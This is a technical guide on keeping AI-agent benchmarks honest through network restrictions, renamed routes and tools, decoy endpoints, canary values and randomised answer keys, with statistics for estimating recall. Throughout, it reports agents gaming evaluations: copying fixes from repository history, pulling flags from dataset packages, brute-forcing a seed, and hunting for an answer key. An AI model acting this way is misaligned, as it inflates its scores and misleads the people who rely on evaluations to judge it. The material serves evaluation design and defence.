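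The stricter harness may not separate retrieval from skill perfectly. Agents lost access to documentation as well as answers, and losing that legitimate help could have lowered some scores. On the other hand, a package registry may hold a version of the project that contains the needed code. Adams and colleagues saw an agent try to download an older release of a project to recover a function from it.

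Poolside's experience shows why designers hesitate to block the web completely. When the team blocked GitHub, it found that its own software needed the site to set up and grade tasks, and that agents sometimes had good reasons to look at other projects' code. Agents also searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, though not always successfully. Telling agents not to use online solutions reduced the cheating but did not end it. Some cases were hard to classify. One agent drew on a published program that solved a similar problem without copying it, as a good programmer might.

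In question-and-answer benchmarks, the agent may find a page that lists the answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study by the data company Scale AI, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They checked whether the agents retrieved pages from Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, with the benchmark's name in the address. Each agent retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA.

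When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell by about 15%, but only on the questions for which an agent had retrieved a leaked copy. One agent had found leaked copies of 84 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Losing 15 percentage points on those would mean about 13 fewer correct answers, or half a point on the total score. Han and colleagues argue that even small leaks matter on this benchmark because a one-point change can alter the ranking.

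Comparing accuracy before and after blocking was necessary because the leaked questions might have been easier or harder than the rest. On GPQA, agents did no better on leaked questions than on others, yet blocking Hugging Face lowered one agent's accuracy on the leaked ones.

The true number of leaks is probably higher, because the researchers detected only Hugging Face pages with recognisable addresses. When they limited the search to pages published before each benchmark came out, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. This suggests that later pages had raised the scores, although the date filter was imperfect. The owners of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to their official files on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies.

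*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak when an agent searches the web. At the mildest level, the search results contain web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's number. At the next, the agent finds the article or passage that the question is based on, which narrows the search considerably. At the most serious, it finds the answer itself. A designer who checks transcripts only for copied answers will miss the two milder levels.

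Anthropic has also reported that one of its models recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and went looking for the answer key.

### How much a leak adds to a score

An agent that retrieves an answer might have solved the task anyway, so the share of tasks with retrieved answers can greatly overstate how much retrieval raised the score. In Cursor's figures, Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro. If 63% of its passes involved retrieval, counting them all as failures would reduce its score to about 32%, but it still scored 73.0% in the stricter harness. If that harness changed only access to the answers, the model could solve, without retrieval, roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix. It may have solved some of these from memory, which closing the web and the history does not prevent.

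The drop from 64% to 1.5% in Endor Labs' extreme case has the same problem. Compagna counted all 163 tasks with confirmed cheating as failures. The final score of 1.5% means that the agent securely solved 3 of the other 37, or about 8%. Three solutions are too few for a good estimate, and those 37 tasks may have been unusually easy or hard. But the same model later scored 8.4% in Claude Code under the longer instructions, when it cheated very little, so the corrected score of 1.5% probably understates what the model could do, even though the original 64% was plainly false.

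Anthropic used both kinds of correction for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. In the single-agent setup, it found three more questions with what it calls "unintended solutions" and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent setup, it found 11 such questions, blocked the pages that had leaked the answers, and reran them. The agents still answered eight correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by nearly 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

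Rerunning the affected tasks is the fairer correction when a designer can close the leak, but it doesn't remove a solution the model has memorised. In that case, the designer can publish scores with and without the suspected tasks, as Endor Labs has begun to do, or change the task so that the memorised solution no longer works.

### A checklist for designers

In the hypothetical web shop, the designers would list every place that holds the solution to each flaw. For task 37, these include the public walkthroughs, which an agent could find online or a model could have seen in training. The shop's version history may contain the commit that introduced the flaw. The environment may also still contain the solution script the designers used to confirm that the task works. For each place, they would then decide whether to remove the answer, block access to it or change the task. They should also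 tell the agent which sources it may not use.

| Channel | What to look for | Countermeasure | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fixes, release notes and walkthroughs published before the model's training ended | Change the names and structure of the task, or use unpublished tasks; report scores with and without suspected recall | Recall that leaves no trace in the code or the edits |
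| Version history | Later commits, other branches and tags; task names that contain a commit hash, as in SWE-bench Pro | Give the agent a new history with a single commit; restore the original only for scoring | The same history on a public website |
| Installed software and leftover files | Repaired copies of the project, old builds, solution scripts, hidden tests | Search the finished environment for text from the reference fix and delete what turns up | Copies that use different wording |
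| Code-hosting sites and package registries | The project's public code, and releases that contain the fix | Block the network by default; allow only the components and versions that the task needs | Answers inside a permitted download |
| Other web pages | Answer lists, copies of the dataset, articles behind the questions, search results that name the benchmark | Block known sources, search transcripts for the question text, and rerun affected tasks | Reworded copies and sites that nobody has listed |

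## Renaming routes, files and other identifiers

A memorised solution to a web task is mostly a list of names: the route to request, the parameter to change, the account to attack. Models can recite such lists for well-known practice targets. Terra Security, which sells penetration testing, describes an example in its guide *How To Evaluate AI-Assisted And AI-Driven Testing Systems And Tools*. It told models only that their target was OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used for practice, and asked which flaws to expect. Claude gave the login route, /rest/user/login, and an input that gets past the password check, before sending the shop any requests. That request would fail on a copy with a different login route, much as ATI's graphics driver sped up Quake but not a copy renamed "Quack".

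Designers first list the names that identify each task and choose which to change. They then draw an alias for each chosen name, rewrite every reference to it, check that the task still works, and log the mapping so that they can score the run.

### Names that give the answer away

The list of identifiers to rename has to include the application's routes, parameters, files, database fields and page titles, as well as the labels the harness puts around the application: the task's ID, the tag on the packaged environment (its image) and the flag. An agent that sees any of these may be able to look the task up.

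*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* examines a SWE-bench Pro task built from a public commit in the OpenLibrary project. The task's ID contains the commit's hash, a string that identifies one saved change. Claude Opus 4.8 copied the public project, searched its history for the fix and took the finished files. The paper doesn't mention the agent using the hash. A neutral ID would have removed one of several clues, but the task description may still have been enough to find the fix.

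*CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark of hacking challenges, describes an agent working on a challenge called "1nsayne". The agent installed a public dataset's software package, listed its tasks, picked 2018f-rev-1nsayne and printed the flag. Renaming the challenge would have made that entry harder to find, and changing the flag would have made the printed one useless. A harness can avoid the problem by showing the agent a random number instead of the real ID.

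Names that describe the flaw itself help even a system that has never seen the benchmark. In November 2024 the security company XBOW published 104 small web applications, each with at least one flaw. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, explained that outside firms had designed them from scratch, so no model could have memorised them at that point. But one application had "IDOR Eats" in its page titles. IDOR (insecure direct object reference) is the technical term for the application's flaw, a missing ownership check like the one in the web shop's task 37. Another was titled "SSRF Demo", after server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf.

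ZeroPath's *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* (2024) reported these titles. ZeroPath, which sells a scanner that looks for flaws in source code, adapted XBOW's applications to compare such scanners. It deleted the task descriptions, removed revealing comments and renamed files that mentioned the flaw, along with the configuration that referred to them. Many revealing function names and routes, such as /xss and /sqli, remained because the team ran out of time.

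ZeroPath argued that the leftover names had not distorted its results much. For 25 tasks, it had made a second copy that fixed the flaw but kept the suspicious names, and its scanner raised few false alarms on those copies. This is a useful check for other designers to copy, and it shows that the names alone rarely triggered a report. But the scanner could still have used a route name like /sqli to decide where to look, then correctly judged whether the flaw was there.

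The security company Ethiack removed hints from an existing target in a more limited way. Its benchmark, EthiBench, scores agents on how many known flaws they find and report. One target is vuln-bank, a deliberately insecure banking application with 60 listed flaws. *From Controlled to the Wild*, Ethiack's guide to the benchmark's code, describes a patch that changes "Vulnerable Bank" to "Bank" in the page titles, logo and interface documentation. The patch also deletes lists of flaws and sample attacks, marketing text that calls the site insecure, and links to the public project. Ethiack applies the patch to one fixed version of the application because later versions added features that may have flaws its answer key doesn't cover.

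According to Ethiack, the patch leaves the flaws unchanged. However, it deletes an instruction that told the bank's AI support agent to comply with malicious requests. That edit is worth testing because it could easily make the agent harder to manipulate. The listed changes include no routes, so a model that remembers vuln-bank's routes can still use them. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, the paper behind the benchmark, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) warn that scores on public targets may be too high for this reason.

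Names that give away an attack can also make an agent look safer than it is. The benchmark ASB measures how often attackers can trick an agent into calling a malicious tool. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that giving the attacker's tool a neutral name raised the attack's success rate from 36.7% to 48.3% on GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents had apparently used the original names to recognise the malicious tools.

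### From published names to aliases

The best names to change are those that appear in walkthroughs or that would bring one up in a web search. Designers don't need to change every name, and they have to keep the names that the web framework requires and the words that a customer needs to use the shop, such as "Add to basket" on a button.

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a full aliasing scheme for an agent's tools rather than a website's routes. The benchmark gives an agent 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and testing network connections. At the start of each session, it replaces the tools' names with random ones, so that read_file might become fn_x9, and shuffles the tool list. It also disguises the tools' parameters, the labels on their output and the words that report success or failure. The commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and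 ending the session keep their ordinary names so that the agent can always move through the benchmark.

The same method works for routes. Terra Security's guide suggests changing /filter?category= to /browse?type= and the user name "administrator" to "rootuser", though it reports no results from doing so. For the hypothetical web shop, the designers could choose among three styles of alias:

| Page | Published route | Random string | Unrelated word | Plausible name |
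|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order history (task 37) | /orders?id=1042 | /q7x2m?k9=1042 | /harbour?leaf=1042 | /purchases?ref=1042 |
| Product page | /product?sku=88 | /b4tz8?w3=88 | /meadow?stone=88 | /item?code=88 |
| Basket | /cart | /n0vk5 | /lantern | /bag |
| Customer account | /account/profile | /h8rj3/c6p | /willow/feather | /member/details |
| Back office | /admin/stock | /z2md7/y4s | /copper/anvil | /office/inventory |

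A program uses a seed to choose the aliases. The seed is a number that produces the same sequence of random choices each time. If every run has a new seed, an agent can't carry names over from one run to the next, but the designers can still rebuild any run exactly. They should use the same set of seeds for every agent they compare, in case some sets of aliases are easier than others.

The seed must be secret and too long to guess. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes a deliberately constructed test of this weakness, in which an agent had to learn by trial which of several options gave the highest reward. The seed was a visible setting. The agent tried about 200,000 candidate seeds until one reproduced the first round, and then picked the best option every time. Order can leak information too. In another test from the same paper, an agent had to work out which variables caused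 which, and the program listed causes before their effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. If the web shop's aliases were /r1, /r2 and so on in the order of the published routes, a model that knew the original list could translate them back.

Next, the designers replace each name everywhere it occurs. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes two operations that look like renaming. One applies a single mapping throughout, which leaves the program intact. The other chooses a new replacement at every occurrence, so a value stored under one name is later looked up under another. If scores drop after the second operation, the reason could simply be that the code no longer makes sense.

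References to old names in ordinary text are easy to miss. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) gave every tool an opaque name for an experiment on choosing among software tools, and then had to mask 3,220 mentions of the old names in the documentation alone. Where a tool's name was also an ordinary word or number, the researchers masked it only in places that clearly referred to the tool, so some brand names may have remained. The word "orders" causes the same difficulty in the web shop, because it is a route, a database table and a word on half the pages. A blind search-and-replace would damage the text, so the designers need a program that parses the code and distinguishes these uses.

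Running a reference solution after the renaming shows whether the task can still be solved. *Capture the Flags* describes Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites Python hacking challenges in this way and runs each challenge's reference solution on the result. The researchers had to drop several challenges because they contained deliberately broken code that the tool could not parse, or because their reference solution was faulty or missing.

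In the web shop, the designers would translate the solution to task 37 into the new names and confirm that it earns the flag. They would also send the old solution unchanged, which should return an error unless they keep the published route as a decoy. If the old solution still works, the published route still exists somewhere. Finally, a program that follows every link from the front page should reach the same pages as before, because an honest agent can't find a renamed page if the links to it are broken.

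The harness stores the mapping between published names and aliases with the run's results. Reviewers can use it to translate the agent's requests back and to compare runs that used different aliases. The mapping has to stay outside the agent's environment, because an agent that reads it can apply a remembered walkthrough again.

### Random strings or plausible names

An agent can't guess a random string, so if it requests a route like /q7x2m, it must have found a link or some other reference to it. But random strings look unlike anything in a normal shop, so the agent may realise that it is in a test, and its behaviour can change in ways that have nothing to do with memory.

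*NameTrap* (2026) studied whether variable names can lead AI coding agents to write insecure code. With names crafted for this purpose, the attack succeeded in 31.1% of cases on average across six agents. Random names carried no message, but the agents still wrote insecure code in 11.8% of cases with them, compared with 6.6% with neutral, meaningful names.

The effect of renaming also differs between systems. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) tested programs that detect malicious software packages, before and after an obfuscator replaced the packages' identifiers with random 32-character strings. The paper's own detector, which describes what the code does before judging it, lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. SocketAI lost 6.2 points, and one machine-learning detector lost 23.2. Designers therefore can't measure how much renaming lowers one agent's score and use that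 figure to adjust another's.

Misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. The benchmark RoTBench corrupts the names of a model's tools, and in half the items at its "heavy" level, it reassigns each name to a different tool. When *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) replaced all the names with neutral identifiers based on position, the difference between the clean and corrupted versions shrank for every model, in several cases by more than half. The web shop's designers should therefore never give the order history the basket's old name.

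Plausible names disturb an honest agent least and are probably the better choice for most purposes, but an agent may guess them. A tester who gets an error at /orders might well try /purchases next. This is a minor problem, since human testers normally guess routes too, and an agent that has to guess is no longer replaying a walkthrough word for word. A short list of synonyms soon runs out, but combining two words, as in /office/inventory, gives the program many more aliases.

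### Measuring the recall gap

Suppose an agent attempts all 100 of the web shop's tasks twice, once as published and once with aliases. It solves 70 as published and 58 renamed. Before interpreting the 12-point drop, the designers sort the tasks by both results:

| | Solved when renamed | Not solved when renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved as published | 54 | 16 |
| Not solved as published | 4 | 26 |

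Only the 20 tasks that the agent solved in one version but not the other provide evidence about whether renaming made a difference. It solved 16 of these only in the original version and 4 only in the renamed version. It solved another 54 tasks in both versions and failed 26 in both. If renaming had no effect, each of the 20 tasks would be equally likely to go either way. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 20 fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4.

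Of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of 20 tosses, 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196 contain four heads or fewer, a probability of 0.0059. Doubling it, because an equally uneven split in the other direction would also have counted, gives a p-value of about 0.012. Chance alone would rarely produce such a result. Matching the tasks helps considerably here, because a standard test that treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of 100 tasks would give a p-value of about 0.08.

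But some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar names themselves. If renaming lowers the score by 3 points on newly written, unpublished tasks, the recall gap is 70 − 58 − 3 = 9 points.

The names in the new tasks must reveal about as much as the names in the public ones. If the published shop had a page called "IDOR Eats" and the aliases removed that title, the agent would lose a hint as well as a cue to its memory. If the new tasks never contained such hints, the 3 points would not include the effect of losing them, and the designers would wrongly attribute that effect to recall.

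The 9-point recall gap is also less certain than it would seem from the p-value, because the McNemar test applies only to the 12-point drop. The standard error of that drop is √(20 − 12²/100), or about 4.3 points. Suppose the designers measured the 3-point cost on 100 new tasks, of which the agent solved 7 only under ordinary names and 4 only under aliases. The standard error of that cost is √(11 − 3²/100), or about 3.3 points. The recall gap then has a standard error of √(4.3² + 3.3²), or about 5.4 points, and a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 20 points. The designers could be confident that renaming lowered the score but not that recall was the reason. With four times as many tasks of both kinds and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between about 4 and 14 points.

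Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so some tasks would switch between solved and unsolved even without renaming. Running the published version twice shows how much of the change is noise. Conde and colleagues recommend repeated runs and reporting the size of a difference alongside its p-value. In one of their comparisons, with three runs per system, two systems differed by 12.35% on a score that combines flaws found and false alarms. The difference was large compared with the variation between runs, but its p-value was 0.058, just above the usual threshold. A small renaming experiment can easily miss a real recall gap in the same way.

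The designers can run each task several times under each set of names and compare the agent's success rates task by task. Repetition reduces the noise from the agent's behaviour but doesn't make up for having few tasks. Conde and colleagues also suggest running the versions at the same time, because companies sometimes change the models behind their online services without notice.

### Experiments on renamed tasks

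An early experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Every model tested scored lower when the numbers changed, while changing only the names of people and things had less effect. Some of the drop may have come from memorised answers, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The models are long out of date, though later benchmarks still use the method.

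*Capture the Flags* tested renaming on hacking challenges. The researchers took 16 Python challenges from two public collections and ran 13 model configurations five times on each version of each challenge. The models solved 98.0% of the original challenges and 97.3% of those in which a tool called Evolve-CTF had renamed every variable, function and class, and they used about the same number of commands on both.

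This is good evidence that current models can read code with unfamiliar names, but weak evidence about whether they recall solutions. The researchers deliberately chose challenges that models could already solve reliably, and some required little more than running a supplied script. A model that had memorised such a challenge could still solve the renamed version by ordinary means, so its score would not fall. The recall gap only reveals memorisation on tasks that an agent can't solve without it.

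Changing the code's structure had a much larger effect. When the tool inserted redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments together, the success rate fell to 64.0%, and renaming the original identifiers as well lowered it to 55.7%. Renaming therefore lowered the rate by less than one percentage point on simple code and by about eight on cluttered code. Memorisation probably doesn't explain these drops, because the cluttered versions took more work, with models issuing almost twice as many commands. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures occurred because a model had used up its text allowance, so the drop might have been much smaller with a larger allowance.

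Toh and colleagues found a far larger effect from scrambled tool names. Across 15 models, the share of sessions in which an agent completed all five tasks fell from 93% with ordinary names to 32% with scrambled ones. GPT-5.4's share fell from 100% to 10%. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash still completed every session, but Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 81 actions instead of 25 and Claude Sonnet 5 needed 116 instead of 26.

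This drop may not involve any recall of solutions, because the benchmark fills in the details of each task afresh and so leaves no finished answer to remember. The agents lost the meaning of the names, the descriptions of the parameters and the usual labels on the output. In Evolve-CTF's challenges, by contrast, an agent could still read the code and see what a renamed function did. A renamed web shop is closer to those challenges, since its pages still have headings, buttons and links. If a designer removed these labels too, the drop could be nearer to the one that Toh and colleagues measured, and without new tasks for comparison the designer might mistake it for a recall gap of 60 points.

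The three models that completed every session also show why designers should record the number of actions as well as the score. An agent that loses a memorised shortcut may still find the flag after a long search, earning the same score but sending many more requests. Under a strict request limit, the same search would fail, so the size of the gap in scores depends partly on the limit.

In another version of the experiment, Toh and colleagues reassigned a quarter of the tool names between tasks within a session. Qwen 3.6 27B completed 25% of sessions instead of 55%, and several models kept calling tools by their old names. Changing names mid-session tests how well an agent adapts, so a benchmark meant only to prevent recall of memorised solutions should keep its aliases fixed until the run ends.

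### What renaming leaves recognisable

An alias hides a route's original address but leaves the page unchanged. An agent that opens the renamed web shop may recognise the wording of the front page and remember that the order history never checks who owns an order. It can then follow the "Your orders" link to /harbour, change the number at the end and take the flag. This takes three requests instead of one, but the agent still recalled the flaw. Because its score doesn't fall, the recall gap underestimates how much it remembered. A gap near zero therefore doesn't prove that an agent worked everything out for itself.

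Designers can rewrite the page text, product names and layout along with the routes, but they then have more references to update and more ways to break a task. They can also change the program's logic. Terra Security suggests moving a flaw from the web address into the body of a request, or slightly altering the code around it. In task 37, the shop might now check ownership when a customer views an order but not when the customer downloads the invoice. Repeating the walkthrough will then fail, but an agent that understands this kind of flaw should find it.

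Each such change needs a new reference solution and a new check that the task is about as hard as before. It also weakens the comparison with the published version. Renaming alone leaves the task the same, but once the flaw has moved, scores may drop only because invoices are a less obvious place to look.

Aliases lose their value once they become public. If the designers release a single renamed copy of the shop, people will write walkthroughs for it, and later models may learn that the order history is at /harbour. Using a fresh seed for each run prevents this by changing the names. This takes more computing time, since the designers have to rebuild and check the shop for every seed and run several seeds to average out chance differences between them. Outsiders also can't reproduce a result until the designers release its seed, which is safe once the seed has been retired.

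Fresh seeds are less effective against a developer who deliberately trains on the benchmark. If the renaming program is public, the developer can generate thousands of copies of the shop and train a model on them. Every copy has the same flaws under different names, so the model learns to identify the order history by what it does. To counter this, the designers need flaws the developer has never seen, which they can generate from a secret seed or write by hand and keep unpublished.

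## Decoy endpoints, canary values and false answers

Renaming lowers the score of an agent that depends on remembered routes, but it doesn't show which runs depended on them. A trap can sometimes identify those runs. Once the designers of the hypothetical web shop have moved the order history to an alias, they can use the old route as a trap and log every request to it. How strongly a request suggests memorisation depends on how else the agent could have reached that route.

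### The published route as a dead end

In the published shop, the walkthrough for task 37 sends a request to /orders?id=1042. The simplest dead end records that request and returns the shop's ordinary "page not found" error, so an honest agent that tries the route wastes only one request. A more elaborate version returns a working page with an empty order history, so that an agent following the walkthrough also sends the memorised input. This gives stronger evidence, but an honest agent that stumbles on the page may waste time there. In both versions, the old route must not appear in any link, site map or script, or an agent could find it by exploring.

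The log should contain the full address, the input and the number of earlier requests. A request for /orders after forty wrong guesses means little, since the name is an obvious one to try. If the designers have also renumbered the orders, an opening request for /orders?id=1042 is hard to explain unless the agent knows the public version. The agent may have read a walkthrough online during the run, so a reviewer has to rule that out before attributing the hit to memory. The hit alone shouldn't void the run, because the agent may have later found the flaw honestly at its new address.

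Old flags work in the same way and don't require a decoy page. The shop's flags are new, so those in the walkthroughs are now wrong, and the grader can check each submission against a list of the old ones. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) mentions a case in which broken tasks served this purpose by accident. The research organisation Transluce found that Claude 3.5 "solved" them by supplying memorised answers.

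Honest agents also submit many wrong flags. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, though no guess succeeded. In *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted 106 wrong flags for one challenge, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet submitted 71 for another before it succeeded. A hundred guesses have no realistic chance of matching a long random string, but they might match a readable phrase built from the challenge's name, so designers should put only random flags on the list.

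### Endpoints that look useful but lead nowhere

The designers can also add an endpoint that the public shop never had, such as /orders/export, which returns a convincing invoice containing a false flag. No agent can have memorised this page, so an agent that requests it has guessed a common name. If it then submits the false flag, it has failed to check what it found.

This is fair only if the agent has a way to discover the truth. The invoice might be the same for every order number, so one more request would expose it as false. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a similar rule in *ATOBench* when they fed false responses to agents testing a web application. Before using a false response, they confirmed that the agent could still reach valid evidence by another path.

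The log should record visits to decoy endpoints separately from submissions of false flags. A visit is ordinary exploration and should carry no penalty, while a submitted false flag counts as a false alarm. Neither voids the run. The decoys also help interpret requests for the old route. An agent that requests /orders, /export, /invoices and /backup in quick succession is probably working through a list of common names, so its request for /orders is weak evidence of memorisation.

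### Canaries in places no solver needs

Security testers plant random strings to prove that an attack worked. Dolan-Gavitt, in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, describes how XBOW puts them in a file on the server, in the database, on an internal web server or in another user's private profile. An agent that returns the string must have got past a barrier. In a benchmark, flags prove that an attack worked, and canaries mark places outside the task, such as the folder of reference solutions or the grader's configuration.

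Abdelnabi and colleagues say that if an agent reproduces a canary value, its score "must not be trusted". CAISI discovered one leak without a canary, when it realised that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file left accessible to them.

The harness should generate new canaries for every run and use a different one in each place, so that each value identifies its run and location. It should then search the agent's requests, submissions and tool output for these values, including in common encodings. An agent can read a file without printing it, so it also helps to log file access and store the log outside the agent's environment.

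A hit normally voids the run, but it is poor evidence of intent, because an agent that searches the whole disk for the word "flag" may print a canary without having looked for the grader's files. The designers must also ensure that no honest solution reaches the canary. Some flaws let an attacker read any file on the server, and an agent that exploits one is doing what the task asks. Dolan-Gavitt describes a related false alarm with home storage devices, which let their users read every file by design, so reading a planted file on one doesn't prove a flaw. In the web shop, the safest place for a canary is somewhere an attacker couldn't reach even by taking over the whole shop, such as the separate machine that runs the grader.

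### Canary strings in published files

A canary string in the benchmark's own files concerns the model's training, not any single run. The best-known example comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks released in 2022. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that each task contains a long random identifier, which testers can use to detect whether a model trained on the tasks. Developers can also filter out every document that contains the string from their training data. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings so that a single filter would catch them all.

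The filter has often failed, or developers haven't used it. According to the LessWrong post, the string has turned up in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reliably produces the string and infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

A model can learn the canary string without seeing a single task, because people also put the string in blog posts and discussions about evaluation. There is much better evidence that GPT-4 saw the tasks themselves. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), which relays somebody else's tests, reports that the base model recalled large portions of the code for 4 of 19 benchmark tasks. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) also lists BIG-bench in GPT-4 as a known case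 of contamination, citing OpenAI. A tester who gets the string out of a model should therefore ask for the tasks too.

According to the LessWrong post, Google chooses not to filter on canary strings and relies on other, weaker methods. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini disagrees, and says Google removes text that contains benchmark questions whether or not it includes a canary. This would also catch copies reposted without the string. If so, Gemini could have learned the string but none of the questions. Outsiders can't check this. A company could also use both filters, as the commenter would prefer.

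A model that fails to produce the canary string may still have trained on the benchmark. Its developer may have deleted the string and kept the tasks, or the model may not have memorised it. Many benchmarks never had a canary. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that four widely used tests, ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, have none, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence of contamination. The string also doesn't help with answers that an agent finds during the test. Angulo and colleagues treat those as a property of the run, so nobody can certify a benchmark free of them when it is released.

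*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, puts a canary in every private item and deliberately omits it from the public items, which serve as a clean sample for measuring false alarms. Under this design, if a model reproduces the canary and its developer never had access to the private items, that would count as a sign of a leak. But the canary also appears in the project's public repository, so a model could have learned it there without seeing any private items. Using different canaries for the repository and the private items would remove this ambiguity.

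| Device | Web-shop example | Most likely meaning of a hit | Other explanation to rule out | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published route as a dead end | A request for /orders?id=1042 | The agent knows the public version | A guess; a walkthrough found during the run | Flag the run for review |
| Published flag | The task 37 flag from a walkthrough | The agent knows the public version | Retrieval; a guessable flag | Reject the answer and review the agent's other passes |
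| Plausible but useless endpoint | The false flag from /orders/export | Poor verification | A false page with no means of exposing it | Count a false alarm |
| Canary in a forbidden place | A value from the grader's configuration | The agent got outside the task | An honest solution that passes through the file | Void the run and close the opening |
| Canary string in published files | The model completes the string without tools | Training data included text with the string | Discussions that quote the string | Flag all the model's scores on the benchmark |

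### How much a hit proves

Suppose that 10% of runs on the web shop rely on recall, and that 80% of those runs hit a decoy at a common route, as do 20% of the other runs. Out of 1,000 runs, the 100 that rely on recall produce 80 hits and the other 900 produce 180, so only about 31% of the 260 hits come from recall. Voiding every run with a hit would throw out more than two legitimate runs for each one that relied on recall.

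If the sign is an old random flag, which honest runs submit only 0.1% of the time, the same 80 hits come with about one false alarm, so the probability that a hit is recall is about 99%. Dolan-Gavitt makes the same point with a medical example. When a disease affects one person in 10,000, a positive result from a test that is 99% accurate is right only about 1% of the time.

Assuming that 80% of runs that recall a solution would submit an old flag is optimistic, since an agent may remember how to solve a challenge but not its flag. In *Reveree*, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled 7.4% of one competition's flags. That is a share of challenges, not runs, but it suggests a figure nearer 10% than 80%, so the last row of the table uses 10%.

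| Sign | Share of recalling runs that show it | Share of honest runs that show it | Chance of recall after a hit | Chance of recall without a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a common published route | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Old random flag, often remembered | 80% | 0.1% | 99% | 2.2% |
| Old random flag, rarely remembered | 10% | 0.1% | 92% | 9.1% |

Even if models rarely remember a flag, its appearance is strong evidence of recall, because honest runs almost never produce it. When the flag doesn't appear, the chance that the run relied on recall falls only from 10% to 9.1%.

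Several weak hits count as separate evidence only if they are independent. If an agent hit two independent decoys with the rates in the first row, the probability would rise to 64%. But an honest agent that works through a list of common names will hit both decoys for the same reason, so the second hit adds almost no evidence.

These calculations need an honest hit rate, which the designers have to measure. They can write a new shop that no model could remember, put a decoy at an equally common route and count the hits. Even a weak decoy can then be used to estimate how common recall is across all runs. Suppose a share h of all runs hit the decoy on the public shop, with honest runs hitting it at rate f and recalling runs at rate d. The share of runs that rely on recall is then (h − f)/(d − f). In the example this is (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 10%. The rate d is usually unknown, but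 it can't exceed 1, which gives a lower bound of 0.06/0.80, or 7.5%. The designers can conclude from this that some runs relied on recall, but they can't identify which ones.

Runs that don't trigger a decoy should be interpreted with the same caution. Some of the flags that Milner and colleagues traced were exposed in the environment, and an agent that picks up an exposed flag may never go near a decoy.

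### A randomised answer key

Designers can also put the decoy in the answer key. In 2025, Ishida and colleagues proposed writing questions with several correct answers and marking only one, chosen at random, as right. This caps the score an honest system can expect. In the web shop, for example, a flaw might expose the orders of two customers. The question would ask for a customer whose orders are exposed, and the key would name only one of the two.

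With two correct answers per question, even a perfect solver will on average match the key on only 100 of 200 questions. Always choosing the first customer it finds doesn't change this average, because the designers chose the key's answers by independent coin tosses. The standard deviation is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1, so 120 matches would be 2.8 standard deviations above the expected score. The exact probability of 120 or more matches is about 0.003. A system that scores this high has very probably been exposed to the key.

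The probability applies to one system chosen in advance. If the designers test 100 honest systems that all score at the cap, they have roughly a one-in-four chance of wrongly accusing at least one, so a public leaderboard needs a stricter threshold.

The test also misses many cases of memorisation. A perfect solver that had memorised a tenth of the key would expect 110 matches and reach 120 only about 8% of the time. Weaker systems can memorise more of the key without being detected. If a model can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised 30% of the key, it expects 60 matches from memory and 42 from the remaining 140 questions. Its total of 102 would not raise suspicion, although it would have scored about 60 without memory. The test also requires questions with two equally good answers, and it halves the expected score of any system that hasn't memorised the key.

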